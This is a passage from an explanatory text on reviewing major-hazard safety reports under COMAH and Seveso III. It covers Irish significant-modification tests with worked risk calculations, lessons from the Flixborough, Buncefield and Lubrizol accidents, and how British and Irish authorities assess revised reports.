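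Ireland's competent authority, the Health and Safety Authority (HSA, separate from Britain's HSE), has a more practical method. Its *Guidance on 'Significant Modifications' Under the COMAH Regulations* (2023) divides the decision into a fairly quick preliminary check and, for changes that fail it, a detailed estimate of the risk. HSA prepared the guidance with a working group that included people from Pfizer, Intel, Eli Lilly and several fuel and gas companies. These members knew what operators could realistically calculate, but their employers also had an interest in a test that was not too demanding.

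### The preliminary check

In the preliminary check, the operator works out how far the effects of a fire, explosion or toxic release would reach before and after the change. HSA sets the level of harm at which to draw the boundary:

- for a fire, heat radiation of 6.8 kilowatts per square metre;
- for an explosion, a blast pressure of 168 millibars;
- for a toxic release, the exposure that would kill 1% of people.

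The operator must carry out the detailed analysis if the change would move any of these boundaries outwards. It must also do so if the boundaries stay in place but the change would mean that an accident could affect more people, harm them more severely or be more likely to affect them. The operator considers harm to the environment in a similar way.

The operator must make this comparison before it counts any new safeguards. Suppose it wants to double the contents of a tank and also fit an automatic shut-off valve. If it counted the valve at this stage, it could decide that a fire would be no worse than before and record the change as minor, even though nobody had examined the valve in detail. HSA wants the operator to consider the larger fire first and assess the valve in the detailed analysis.

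A log entry is enough if the preliminary check shows that the change is not potentially significant. HSA's example is a new pump in an area that already has several. In process industries such as chemicals, HSA expects the operator to look first at what could go wrong, for example in a *HAZOP* (hazard and operability study), in which a team works through the process asking what would happen if the flow, temperature or pressure departed from the design. If the risk is no greater than the operator has already reported to HSA, the operator can log the change. It keeps the entry and the supporting analysis on site for three years so that inspectors can check them. If it later discovers that the risk is significantly greater than it thought, it must notify HSA and carry out the detailed analysis.

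The log form does not quite match this procedure. On it, the operator has to confirm that after the change the annual risk of death will be below 1 in 1,000,000, or that the environmental risk will be broadly acceptable, or both. However, the preliminary check mainly compares consequences and does not require the operator to calculate an annual risk. An operator whose site already has a risk of 1 in 100,000 could install a harmless extra pump and still be unable to confirm the statement about human risk. Operators would find the form easier to complete honestly if they only had to state whether the change made anything worse.

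### The detailed estimate

In the detailed analysis, the operator estimates the annual risk of death for a person in the affected area. For each accident that could kill someone there, it multiplies three numbers, and then it adds the results:

individual risk = Σ (accident frequency × probability of death × share of time present)

For people on site, HSA compares the result with two limits. Below 1 in 1,000,000 a year, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, the operator must show that it has made the risk ALARP. It has to look for *additional technical measures*, meaning technical safeguards beyond normal good practice, and justify rejecting any of them. Above 1 in 10,000, HSA will not normally accept the modification unless it lowers a risk that was already too high. This limit is ten times stricter than the 1 in 1,000 that HSA regards as just tolerable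 for existing risks on site, because operators are supposed to improve safety continuously.

Outside the site, the main limit is 1 in 1,000,000 a year, or 5 in 1,000,000 if all the neighbours are industrial. The operator assumes someone is always present, even on land that is now an empty field, because people may live or work there later. HSA explains the lower figure in terms of lifetime risk. Over 80 years, an annual risk of 1 in 1,000,000 adds up to 80 in 1,000,000, slightly less than the 1 in 10,000 that HSA treats as insignificant. For comparison, HSA puts the lifetime risk of dying on Irish roads, at the 2014 rate, at about 1 in 312.

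HSA considers that the legal duty to review applies as soon as the preliminary check shows that a change is potentially significant. The detailed analysis therefore determines how much the operator has to do about the risk and whether the planning authority becomes involved. If the operator finds that additional safeguards would cancel the whole increase in risk, HSA no longer classes the change as significant, but the operator must still update its documents and send them in advance so that HSA can check the calculation.

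The guidance includes five worked examples. All of them are fictitious, and HSA warns operators not to copy the figures for real sites.

### A storage tank with new contents

A company stores a toxic liquid in a tank and wants to use the tank for a different toxic liquid. The tank stands in a *bund*, a walled area that would hold everything in the tank if it leaked. A major leak could come from a hole in the tank, a broken pipe or a complete failure of the tank. The company expects a combined rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ major leaks a year, or about one in 9,000 years. Changing the liquid does not affect the size or frequency of a leak.

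The company then models the vapour ten metres from the bund. With the old liquid, the concentration would be about 2,000 parts per million and would kill 3% of the people there. With the new liquid, it would be 1,200 parts per million but would kill 8.5%, because the new liquid is more toxic. Someone who compared only the concentrations would wrongly conclude that the change made the tank safer.

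| | Old liquid | New liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Major leaks per year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Share of exposed people who would die | 3% | 8.5% |
| Annual risk for someone always present | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.35 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Annual risk for someone present 25% of the time | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The preliminary check shows more severe consequences, so the company has to make a detailed estimate. It multiplies 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ by 0.085, which gives 9.35 × 10⁻⁶, and then by 0.25, because nobody spends more than a quarter of their time at this spot. The result is an annual risk of about 2.3 in 1,000,000, which falls between the two limits. The company must therefore consider additional measures and give HSA good reasons for any it rejects. It could also refine the estimate, for example by allowing for wind direction.

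HSA uses the total risk after the change, not the increase of 6.05 × 10⁻⁶. It does not calculate the old liquid's risk to someone present a quarter of the time, but the same method gives about 0.8 in 1,000,000. The change therefore moves these workers from a broadly acceptable risk to one the company has to justify, even though the tank, the bund and the number of leaks stay the same.

In a variation on the example, one end of the bund is next to the site boundary. The 25% no longer applies, because the limit outside the site assumes that someone is always there. The risk there is 9.35 in 1,000,000, more than nine times the normal limit, so the company has to look for measures to protect people outside the site as well.

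### An explosive substance in a warehouse

The warehouse example shows why the risk to one person is not always enough to decide whether a change requires a review. The operator has bid for a contract to store up to 10 tonnes of a solid that could explode from shock, friction or fire. The warehouse is a lower-tier site and would remain one, so it has no safety report, but the operator must still consider whether the change requires a review of its notification, prevention policy and management system. None of the substances already there pose this kind of hazard, so the operator must carry out the detailed analysis.

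The main danger is a fire that reaches the new material. The operator expects a minor fire once in 1,000 years and a major one once in 10,000 years. It assumes that 10% of minor fires and 50% of major fires would cause an explosion:

(10⁻³ × 0.1) + (10⁻⁴ × 0.5) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ explosions a year

An explosion could kill people up to 50 metres away. The warehouse operates for 60 hours a week, so an employee is present for at most 36% of the time. This gives an annual risk of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, a little over half the limit of 1 in 10,000. The operator argues that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

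HSA is not satisfied. The estimate covers only the explosion, not the other major accidents that could kill the same employee. The operator also hasn't identified any additional measures, although the warehouse has no sprinklers and the explosive material could go in a separate building.

The operator has also forgotten the fire brigade. Firefighters would take 15 minutes to arrive and would probably be fighting the fire when the explosion happened, including at night when the warehouse is empty. To deal with accidents that could kill several people at once, HSA uses an *expectation value*. This is the increase in risk, expressed as chances in a million a year, multiplied by the number of people who would die. If six firefighters were present and the blast killed 83% of them, about five would die:

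150 × 5 = 750

The limit is 450, so the operator has to provide a more detailed assessment of *societal risk*, the risk of accidents that kill many people. This assessment includes an *FN curve*, a graph of how often accidents could be expected to kill at least a given number of people. The operator must also have a competent person compare the costs and benefits of further safeguards.

Minor fires account for two-thirds of the expected explosions because they are ten times as common as major ones, so preventing them from spreading seems the best safeguard to try first. If sprinklers put out every minor fire before it reached the drums, the frequency would fall to 50 in 1,000,000 and the expectation value to 250, well below the limit. Real sprinklers would not be perfect, but this possible reduction shows why HSA regarded them as an obvious option.

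HSA would also be concerned because the site cannot contain the contaminated water from firefighting, and much of it would probably reach a nearby stream. The operator would therefore also need a fuller environmental assessment.

### A change that only moves people

Adding an office building can be a significant change even though the building contains no dangerous substances. In another example, a pharmaceutical company wants to put 70 employees in an office 200 metres from a possible chlorine leak and 230 metres from a vessel holding 20 tonnes of pressurised flammable gas. If the vessel burst in a fire, the heat at the office would be 15.4 kilowatts per square metre, more than twice the boundary for the preliminary check. The company must therefore carry out the detailed analysis.

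The fireball would last only 12 seconds, and the company estimates the risk of death from it at less than 1 in 10,000,000 a year. The risk from chlorine is about 2 in 10,000,000. This time the change passes the numerical test, but the analysis still led HSA to recommend more fire-resistant cladding and fewer windows on the side of the building that faces the vessel.

HSA wants operators to consider modifications at the concept stage, because the best safeguard may be a different location, substance or process, and operators lose those options once they have signed contracts or poured foundations.

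### The limits of the numbers

The Irish test is much clearer than the word "significant", but it covers only the risks that the operator has recognised. It might not have led to a review of the Flixborough pipe. The reactors would have held the same liquid at the same temperature and pressure with or without the pipe, so the worst release might have looked no worse than before. The result would then have depended on whether the operator thought a release had become more likely, and people who saw the pipe as routine plumbing would probably have said no.

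The detailed analysis might not have helped either. Operators start from standard failure frequencies in HSA's land-use planning guidance, which can't show that someone designed a particular pipe without considering the forces on it. A HAZOP or a competent mechanical engineer would have been more likely to find the flaw. The numerical test therefore works best alongside ordinary engineering checks, which must establish that the equipment will perform as assumed in the calculation.

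HSA's example of a new pharmaceutical process has a similar weakness. A company runs up to four processes in a building and wants to add a fifth. To estimate the risk to a worker, it multiplies its own safety target for each process, 1 in 100,000 a year, by five and adjusts for working hours. The result is 1.15 in 100,000, which is between HSA's two limits. But the calculation assumes that every process meets the target, so the estimate is too low if one of them does not.

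### A doubled inventory in the log

HSA also gives an example of a wrong decision by an operator. A terminal stores 12,000 cubic metres of Class I petroleum, the most flammable class, in a tank that could hold 24,000. An automatic safety system prevents further filling. The operator decides to double the quantity, which increases the number of road tankers from 100 to 200 a day. After a preliminary check, it concludes that the change is not significant and records it in the log.

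This conclusion is partly correct, because the standard leak frequencies apply to each tank and the number of tanks has not increased, so a leak from a tank is no more likely. But if the tank failed completely, far more petroleum would now spill over the bund, which could feed a much larger fire and reach a sensitive estuary. The risk at the tanker loading bay would also double, because twice as many tankers would fill up there. Looking at the consequences, as the preliminary check requires, would have shown that the change needed a detailed analysis.

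The mistake is easy to understand because the terminal would look much the same. The operator only has to raise the level at which the safety system stops the flow, without building a tank. A company that looks for modifications in its list of construction projects could miss the change.

In the example, an inspector reads the log during a routine visit, questions the entry and prohibits storage above the original quantity. The log lets the inspector find the error, but only after the operator has made the decision, and a less attentive inspector could have missed it. The log would have had no entry if the operator had not recognised the increase as a modification.

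### Small changes that add up

The five-year review should catch small changes that add up to a significant one, but five years is a long time to wait if those changes have already weakened an important safeguard.

The crack in the Flixborough reactor came from a small change in working practice. Staff had sprayed cooling water on occasional minor leaks of cyclohexane. The water contained nitrates from an earlier treatment, which slowly corroded the steel. According to the Department of Employment inquiry, management did not know at the time that this could happen. Because of the crack, the plant removed the reactor and installed the pipe in its place. Few people, if any, would have considered spraying water on a leak a modification.

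An operator can reduce this problem by comparing the risk after each change with the risk it last reported to the authority, which makes a gradual increase harder to overlook. Five changes that each increase the risk by 15% together double it, but an operator that compares each change only with the plant as it was the day before may dismiss all five. HSA recommends the comparison with earlier reports for the initial assessment in process industries, but its formal procedure for the preliminary check refers to the "current" consequences. Operators would do well to use the earlier reports for both.

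The limit of 450 for the expectation value has the same gap, because it applies to the increase from a single modification. Three changes that each added 200 would all stay below the limit, although together they would add 600. The limits on individual risk are better in this respect because they apply to the total risk after the change, including any earlier increases.

Another weakness is that operators may discard log entries too soon. HSA asks them to keep entries for three years, but safety report reviews can be five years apart. An operator that discards each entry after three years will have lost those from the first two years of a five-year cycle by the time the review begins. Keeping entries until the next full review would add almost no burden.

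### How much of the report to review

Once an operator has decided that a change requires a review, it must decide how much of the safety report to check. HSE's original guide to the 1999 Regulations advised that reviews after new information or management changes needed to cover only the relevant parts. Beals thought this needed clarification. He wanted operators to consider what the change meant for the whole report, then choose the relevant parts and review them in as much depth as the change required.

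The order is important because a change can have effects in unexpected places. The new office in the Irish example hardly affects the description of the chemical process, but it adds 70 people to the emergency plan. An operator that started with the chapter on the process might never get to the evacuation routes. Under the current British rules, the operator must also consider the purposes of the safety report and all the information it must contain.

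### Few reviews in practice

In 2004 HSE had evidence that operators were not using these triggers as it had intended. Beals reported that the number of revised safety reports the authority had received since the first reports arrived was small and "much lower than expected". Most came before modifications to installations or processes. He did not say how many the authority had received or expected.

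Beals offered several explanations. Operators told HSE that they had been too busy preparing their first reports under COMAH and answering the authority's questions about them. Some probably found it hard to tell when a change was significant enough. Beals also thought operators were probably still reviewing their risk assessments but not carrying the results over into the safety report. The count also left out change reviews that led to no revision, which operators did not yet have to report.

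If operators were busy with their first reports, the number of reviews should have risen once those were complete. If they did not understand the threshold, they needed better guidance. If they were assessing changes properly but not updating the safety report, the sites may have been safer than the figures suggested, although emergency planners and inspectors would still have been using old information. Beals planned to publish criteria for significant changes and to have inspectors examine how operators decided whether a review was necessary.

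The limited later evidence does not suggest that the problem was temporary. In 2009 Stoker wrote that most companies had systems for recognising major changes, such as large construction projects, new raw materials and different stock levels, and updated their safety reports accordingly. They had more trouble with apparently minor changes to equipment, staff and software, which their systems often did not record. This is a consultant's impression, not a count, but it fits the Flixborough pipe and the Irish fuel terminal, where the people involved did not see that they had a significant change to assess. In 2023 HSA still had to explain which modifications the Irish Regulations covered, because the Regulations were "not entirely explicit".

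Stoker suggested that anyone who wants to make a change without a formal review should have to justify skipping it. In many companies, though, it is the person asking for a review who has to explain why it is necessary.

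## Reviewing after an accident or new knowledge

An operator can review its safety report before a modification, but it usually has no warning of an accident or a research finding, so it has to review the report afterwards. A major accident at its own establishment always requires a review, while an accident elsewhere, a near miss or a new finding requires one only if the new information justifies it.

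Article 10(5) of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* puts the duties to review after a major accident and after new facts or knowledge in one long sentence. The words "where justified" come near the end, and a reader could easily apply them to both duties. The British regulation, *Review of safety reports*, lists the duties separately. Paragraph (2)(a), on major accidents at the establishment, has no such condition, but paragraphs (2)(b) and (2)(c), on new facts and knowledge, apply only where "a review is justified".

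### An accident at the operator's own site

An operator must do this review even if the cause of the accident seems obvious or the safety report already described that kind of accident. Suppose the operator of a fuel depot estimated that a serious tank fire would happen once in 10,000 years, and one happens in the twelfth year. The operator has to check the assumptions behind the estimate and find out which safeguards failed, although one fire does not prove that the estimate was wrong.

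Britain's separate accident trigger is fairly recent. Beals's list of the triggers in the 1999 Regulations does not include a major accident, so an operator would have had to treat its own accident as a "new fact". This would nearly always have led to a review as well, but the operator could have argued that none was required.

Neither the Directive nor the British regulation sets a deadline for this review. The operator must send in its revisions without delay once it has made them. But official investigations can take years, and an operator that waited for the final findings would rely on a doubtful safety report in the meantime. It is safer to review the report twice, first to correct whatever the accident has plainly disproved and again when the investigators have finished.

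A small fire that staff put out within minutes may not meet the definition of a major accident. It can still lead to a review, but only under the trigger for new knowledge, so the operator has to decide whether the fire revealed anything important about safety.

### No threshold for new knowledge

The knowledge trigger has no "significant consequences" threshold, unlike the modification trigger. Beals acknowledged that the knowledge trigger on its face imposed a very wide duty, since almost any new safety standard or accident report is a new fact.

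The British authority narrowed the duty by advising operators in its guidance that new information was likely to justify a review only if it was relevant to the hazards on their site, the measures needed to prevent or control them, or the arrangements for limiting the harm. A new study of chlorine poisoning would therefore not concern a depot that stores only petrol. Trivial developments would not normally count unless many of them together became significant.

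Beals expected later guidance to define the threshold, perhaps in terms similar to those for modifications, but the 2015 Regulations still do not include a significance test for new knowledge. This is probably an advantage, because the operator of a petrol depot, for example, can see at once that a finding about petrol vapour is relevant but may need a review to learn how much the finding changes the danger distances.

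The British wording is also slightly stricter on near misses. The Directive includes knowledge from them "as far as possible", and the British regulation leaves out this qualification.

### What Buncefield revealed

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, on 11 December 2005 shows how an accident can make the safety reports of other sites out of date. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes, describes a 6-million-litre tank filling with petrol overnight. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the control room no longer saw the level rising and none of the gauge's three alarms could sound. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow was not working either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37. By the time the vapour exploded, shortly after 6:01, more than 250,000 litres had escaped and the cloud was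 about 360 metres across.

The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed no one, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. The MJ, a magazine for British local government, reported £1 billion of damage to the local economy and the evacuation of 2,000 residents. The courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Response to the Buncefield incident*.

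A fire after an overfill would not have surprised anyone, but the force of the explosion did. When vapour burns inside a building, the walls stop the hot gases from expanding and the pressure rises. In the open, the gases can expand, so a severe explosion needs some other mechanism. Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report*, published in August 2007, considered the two known ones:

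- In a *deflagration*, the flame travels through the cloud by burning. Dense pipework can make the gas ahead of it turbulent, which makes the flame accelerate and raises the pressure.
- In a *detonation*, a shock wave and the burning gas behind it travel together faster than sound, at pressures that can exceed 10 bar.

Neither explained everything. Buncefield had little dense pipework, and none in some places where the pressure had been high. The experts thought that trees and undergrowth along a nearby lane might have accelerated the flame instead. They found no clear evidence of a detonation and recommended more research. They also concluded that nobody assessing the depot's hazards before the accident would have anticipated such a severe explosion.

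According to FABIG, an industry group that studies fires and explosions, the blast pressure inside the cloud was generally above 2,000 millibars (200 kilopascals). That is about twelve times the 168 millibars that Ireland's authority uses as its boundary for explosions when an operator checks a modification. An operator that had assumed vapour in the open would only burn could have badly underestimated the danger to its neighbours.

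Other depots could see that this assumption was unsafe without a complete explanation, and the knowledge trigger does not require scientists to have settled the question first. In 2006 an operator could not yet have calculated the pressure reliably, but it could have added a severe explosion to its scenarios, used cautious distances and planned to refine them later.

The accident also gave depots reason to reassess their protection against overfilling. The investigation made 78 recommendations, as the law firm CMS noted in *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*, and IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, counts ten on overfill protection alone. The competent authority, the industry and trade unions then agreed higher standards for every British site that stores large volumes of petrol, and the authority monitored the upgrades. HSE's research covered how operators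 estimated the chance of an overfill and which buildings planners should allow near large petrol depots.

Operators also had to think about where spilled liquid would go. At Buncefield the bunds leaked, and fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the groundwater through drains and soakaways, some of which the operators had not identified.

The COMAH Competent Authority nevertheless concluded in 2011 that its account of Buncefield contained no new lessons about preventing major accidents. The account mainly confirmed known principles, such as responding quickly when safety equipment fails. But applying a familiar lesson can still uncover a new fact about one site. If a depot manager reads about Buncefield, inspects the depot's switches and finds two that do not work, that is a good reason to review the safety report.

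### How operators learn about accidents elsewhere

The official European source is eMARS, an accident database that began under the first Seveso Directive in 1982. Member states must report an accident at a Seveso establishment if it meets the major-accident criteria in Annex VI of Seveso III. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research service, national authorities enter their own reports, and the public can search the database and download the results. Countries outside the EU can contribute voluntarily. The published reports omit the names of companies and places, because authorities and operators are more willing to describe honestly what went wrong if nobody can use the report to blame them.

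The eMARS database is useful for finding patterns but slow to show a new danger. A report takes about three years on average to go through investigation, internal review and translation, and longer if there are legal proceedings. An operator that relied only on eMARS could go through most of a five-year cycle before it learned of an accident at a very similar plant. The reports also vary a lot in detail.

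Reporting delays also affect accident statistics. Hollá and Kočkár analysed eMARS data for 2000 to 2023 and credit Seveso III with a significant fall in accidents, particularly in recent years. But the JRC warns that the figures for the last three years are unreliable because many reports are still missing, which may explain part of the fall.

The database has far fewer near misses than major accidents. A Commission report reproduced on EU Monitor describes near misses as serious incidents that staff eventually brought under control. Countries reported 490 events between 2000 and 2014, according to an EU report reproduced by the Italian compliance website Certifico. Of these, 421 were major accidents, and the other 69, fewer than five a year, were near misses and other events.

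The European Environment Agency took over the database from the JRC in January 2026. The content of the reports stays the same, but each country must confirm that its old data transferred correctly before it can report new accidents. This could temporarily add to the delay.

Operators therefore also need faster sources of information. A regulator can send a safety alert about a faulty component long before the full investigation ends, and trade associations can pass on incidents that never reach a European database. Beals thought operators should not have to gather all this information alone, and that the authority should tell them about investigation results and changes in the law. The JRC also lists public databases in France, Germany, Finland, the United States and Japan.

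In France, the eleven-point review notice requires such a search at least every five years. Tillier and colleagues explain that outside sources include databases, the media and professional associations. If a similar plant has had an accident that the operator's risk analysis doesn't cover, the operator must add it and study it in detail.

The operator's own near misses are the quickest source of new knowledge, since staff can record them the same day. The gauge at Buncefield had stuck intermittently since the tank was serviced in August 2005. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the site's managers and contractors made temporary repairs, and nobody asked why the fault kept returning.

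### From an alert to a recorded decision

Beals's advice suggests a series of steps for operators, though he did not give them a fixed procedure. Suppose a depot with eight tanks receives an alert about the type of switch used at Buncefield. That switch needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position after a test. The supplier had not made this clear, and the contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so it left the padlock off.

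1. **Record the alert.** The operator notes when it arrived and what failed, and makes one person responsible for following it up.
2. **Decide whether it is relevant.** The depot stores petrol and relies on the same type of switch to prevent overfilling, so the alert is relevant. If it used a different type, the operator would still have to ask whether its own switches could fail in a similar way.
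3. **Check the equipment.** An engineer inspects all eight tanks and finds two switches without a padlock. The operator corrects them at once, because the danger should not wait for the paperwork.
4. **Find everything in the safety report that depends on the switch.** This includes the estimated frequency of an overfill, but also the explosion scenario, the maintenance programme and staff training.
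5. **Decide whether to revise the report.** If the padlocks and a better test procedure make the original estimate correct again, the operator may only need to change the description of the test. If it no longer trusts the switches, it must revise the estimate and consider another safeguard.
6. **Record the reasons and inform the authority.** The operator sends any revised text, or confirms that none was needed, with the kind of explanation Beals recommended for every review.

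A simple calculation shows why the switch matters so much. Suppose the operator expects the gauge on a tank to fail during filling once in 10 years, and assumes that the switch then fails one time in 100:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overfills a year

If the switch meant to prevent overfilling fails one time in 100, the operator should expect an overfill once in 1,000 years. If the switch cannot work at all, the operator should expect one every 10 years. The risk is then a hundred times higher than the operator thought, even though the tank looks the same from the outside and the text of the safety report has not changed.

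If the operator decides at the second step that the alert is irrelevant, it has not carried out a review, so even in Britain it does not have to tell anyone. If that decision is wrong, the authority will probably never find out unless an inspector asks for the records. Operators should therefore keep a short note of the alerts they reject and the reasons, as Irish operators log minor modifications.

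### What France added after Lubrizol

The fire at the Lubrizol plant in Rouen began on the night of 25–26 September 2019 and also reached the warehouses of a neighbouring company, NL Logistique. According to the French Ministry of Agriculture's *Retour d'expérience après l'incendie d'un site industriel à Rouen en septembre 2019*, an official review of the response, firefighters put it out in about twelve hours. Nobody was hurt and there was no major pollution of the Seine, but smoke and soot spread as far as the Hauts-de-France region to the north-east. People living under the smoke wanted to know what they were breathing. About 5,250 tonnes of products burned, according to IESF's *Comite Chimie Incendie LUBRIZOL*, an analysis by the French society of engineers and scientists. About 40% was mineral oil, 20% polymers and 10% detergent-type substances.

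An official inquiry, published by Vie publique as *L'incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen*, concluded that the fire risk from stored liquids that burn but do not ignite easily had been underestimated. It also criticised the safety report for concentrating on smaller danger zones and neglecting particular features of the site. Large portable liquid containers helped the fire spread between storage areas.

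France responded with new rules in September 2020, two of which changed the five-year review. Operators must now identify and rank safety technologies that could significantly reduce the risk. Tillier and colleagues explain that the ranking takes into account how much each technology would reduce the probability or severity of an accident, and how its cost compares with that improvement. Operators must then state which ones they will install and when. The authorities decided not to publish guidance on this because they wanted operators to look for solutions suited to their own sites.

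According to DREAL Bretagne, the environmental inspectorate for Brittany, the technologies must be proven and affordable, but the operator has to consider them wherever the accident falls on the French risk grid. This is an important change because a smoky fire that is unlikely to kill anyone could count as acceptable on the grid, which previously gave the operator little reason to look for improvements.

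The other addition is that review notices since 2021 must list the *decomposition products* a fire could release, which are the substances that form when chemicals burn. These can differ from the stored chemicals, so firefighters cannot tell what is in the smoke from an inventory alone. Emergency services can use the list to work out how toxic the smoke could be in the worst case and what the ash might contain.

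With these rules, France required every upper-tier operator to deal with both points, even if it makes nothing like lubricants, rather than letting each operator judge whether the Rouen fire was relevant to its site. The disadvantage is that operators who had sent in their review notice just before the rules changed did not have to rank their safety technologies until their next five-year review, which could be as late as September 2025, six years after the fire. An operator with large stores of combustible liquids should not have waited that long, because the knowledge trigger already applied.

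### Does this trigger come too late?

A review prompted by a major accident at the operator's own establishment can only come after the harm. It can help prevent a second accident there, but at Buncefield the first one had already destroyed most of the site.

The trigger is more useful because it includes accidents at other sites, so thousands of operators can learn from a single accident. But they can do so only if someone investigates it and publishes the findings. The British industry and its experts initially believed that the Buncefield explosion was unprecedented. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board soon found seven earlier incidents elsewhere that seemed somewhat similar, but as far as it knew, nobody had investigated them thoroughly. With better investigations, depots might have learned of the danger years earlier.

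HSE's later *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, carried out with American safety regulators, compared past explosions systematically and found that a high proportion of the large ones happened in little or no wind. The air at Buncefield was also still, which let the cloud spread without dispersing. Even an operator that reads every accident report may miss a pattern like this until someone compares the reports.

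Near misses are a stronger answer to the objection because an operator can learn from them before anyone is hurt. The sticking gauge at Buncefield was new information about an important safeguard, available more than three months before the explosion. If the operator had reviewed the safety report in response, it would have had to ask how much it was relying on the other switch, and might have discovered that the switch did not work. The law already allowed a review at that point, but nobody recognised the need for one.

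Research can also justify a review without any accident or near miss. The trigger is so wider than the objection implies, but it depends heavily on people noticing that ordinary information matters. Operators can make this easier by deciding in advance which events always require a decision about the safety report. A good list would include every failure of a safeguard the report relies on, even if another safeguard worked and nothing spilled.

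## Submitting the review: what national authorities do with it

After a review, the operator sends the competent authority any text it has revised, and the authority decides how closely to check it. Article 10(6) of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires the authority to communicate its conclusions within "a reasonable period". Each country has to decide how long that is and whether an operator may start a modification while inspectors are still reading about it.

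### A guide to the changes

An inspector may receive three rewritten chapters of a report several hundred pages long. Without a guide to the changes, the inspector would have to compare the old and new versions line by line, and could spend hours on drawings that the operator had only tidied up.

HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, a 2015 guide for British operators, recommends sending a short "narrative text" with a revised report. In it, the operator gives an overview of the changes, summarises the main developments in the business and explains how significant it thinks each change is. If the operator also follows Beals's advice and explains what prompted the review and how it was done, the inspector can judge the review as well as the revised report.

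Irish operators should provide a change log that highlights every change since the report that inspectors last assessed, according to the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017). If a fuel depot has added a tank, for example, a good entry would state that the maximum quantity of petrol has risen from 12,000 to 18,000 cubic metres, that a fire could now reach the road, and that pages 61 to 70 contain the new calculation, whereas "Chapter 4 updated" would be useless.

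For a five-year review, the Health and Safety Authority also expects up-to-date information on the site, its substances and processes, where employees work, and the people and natural areas nearby. The operator should take account of technical progress in identifying and controlling hazards. It must also address any improvements it promised in the previous report, and the inspector follows up on any it has not made.

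Both authorities use the guide to the changes to decide how much to read. In Britain, extensive changes can lead to a full assessment instead of a shorter one. In Ireland, if there are too many changes to list in a log, inspectors treat the report as new and assess all of it. This is a sensible way to save time, but the operator's own description then influences how closely the authority looks. In Stoker's terminal example, the operator believed the new valve was equivalent to the old one. If the operator had written that in a change log, an inspector would have had no obvious reason to look further.

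### Four months in Britain, then a site visit

In Britain, the authority's local inspector arranges a *pre-receipt meeting*, normally at least six months before the revised report is due, to discuss the expected changes. The inspector also goes through any corrections still outstanding from the last assessment and from site inspections.

HSE then aims to send its conclusions within four months, or six if the changes are more significant. A completely new safety report can take up to 12 months. The first inspection after the assessment should follow within six to nine months.

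For the depot with a five-year deadline of 1 March 2026, the meeting should have taken place by 1 September 2025. If the operator sent its revised report on the last day, the conclusions were due by 1 July 2026, or by 1 September if the changes were more significant. The inspection would take place six to nine months after the July date, between January and April 2027. An inspector might therefore not compare the new report with the plant until more than a year after the authority received it, unless another inspection came sooner.

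The visit is important because a well-written report can still be wrong. HSE keeps office-based assessment short so that inspectors can spend more time checking whether the site works as the operator has described. Inspecting the valve at Stoker's terminal would be much more useful than rereading the chapter on overfill protection. But inspectors check only a sample, concentrating on the most critical safety measures, especially those most likely to fail. The operator remains responsible for everything they do not check.

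Inspectors assess reports against detailed criteria. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists nine sets, including mechanical engineering, human factors, environmental protection and emergency response. Older guides cover particular kinds of site, including one for warehouses where whisky matures. Operators can read all of these and check their own reports before submitting them.

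After an inspection, the authority aims to send its findings within four weeks. The operator then has four weeks to explain how it will deal with any breaches, and the authority has four more to respond. The findings can include *actions*, which the operator must carry out to comply with the law, and *recommendations*, which go further than the law requires. Inspectors check that the operator has completed the actions but do not follow up the recommendations. A useful but optional safeguard could therefore be forgotten unless the operator records why it accepted or rejected it.

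An operator can challenge a required action. The inspector's line manager looks at the dispute first, then a manager from another region, then an independent panel. Appeals against formal enforcement notices go to an employment tribunal.

### How Irish inspectors grade a report

The Irish authority also aims to reach a conclusion within four months, but has a stricter procedure if the report falls short. Inspectors assess five elements: the description of the site, the prevention policy and management system, the prediction of accidents, the technical measures and the emergency response. The Health and Safety Authority divides these into 42 criteria and gives each one to three stars:

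- one star means that failing the criterion counts as an *omission*;
- two stars mean that it could be a *significant omission*;
- three stars mean that it could be a *serious deficiency*, enough on its own to reject the report.

Eighteen of the 42 criteria have three stars. They include identifying all potential major accidents, showing that the risks are low enough and having a procedure for managing changes to the plant. None of the ten criteria for describing the site has three stars, so a missing list of chemical names is less serious than a missing accident scenario.

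The stars are only a guide. The criterion on using appropriate information to model accidents has two stars, but the guidance adds that failing it would "almost always" be a serious deficiency. This makes sense because every danger distance in the report may depend on that information, so an operator that used the stars to decide where to save effort could make a serious mistake.

If something is missing, the authority explains in writing what it needs. The operator has one chance to provide it, normally within a month, and the authority makes its final decision within another two months. A report sent on 1 March could therefore lead to a request on 1 July, an answer by 1 August and a decision by 1 October. If the answer still leaves a serious deficiency, the authority rejects the report. It can't ask for more information again, so the operator has to submit a new report and the process starts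 again.

Because an operator has only one opportunity, it cannot send a poor draft and let inspectors improve it in stages. To make this fair, inspectors must complete the whole assessment even if they find a serious deficiency on the first day, so that the operator learns about all the problems at once. A month may still be too short to redo a complicated risk analysis, but the authority can allow longer.

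For five-year reviews, inspectors need to assess only some of the criteria, which they select using their judgement and the authority's current policy. In 2016 the policy was to check the predictive elements, which account for nine of the 42 criteria. They cover the accident scenarios, how often equipment fails, how far the effects would reach and whether the risks are low enough. Errors in these parts would probably matter most to the neighbours. But the criterion on managing changes belongs to a different element, and weak change management is one of the main reasons a report no longer matches the plant. Inspectors would have to find that weakness during site inspections.

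### Waiting for permission

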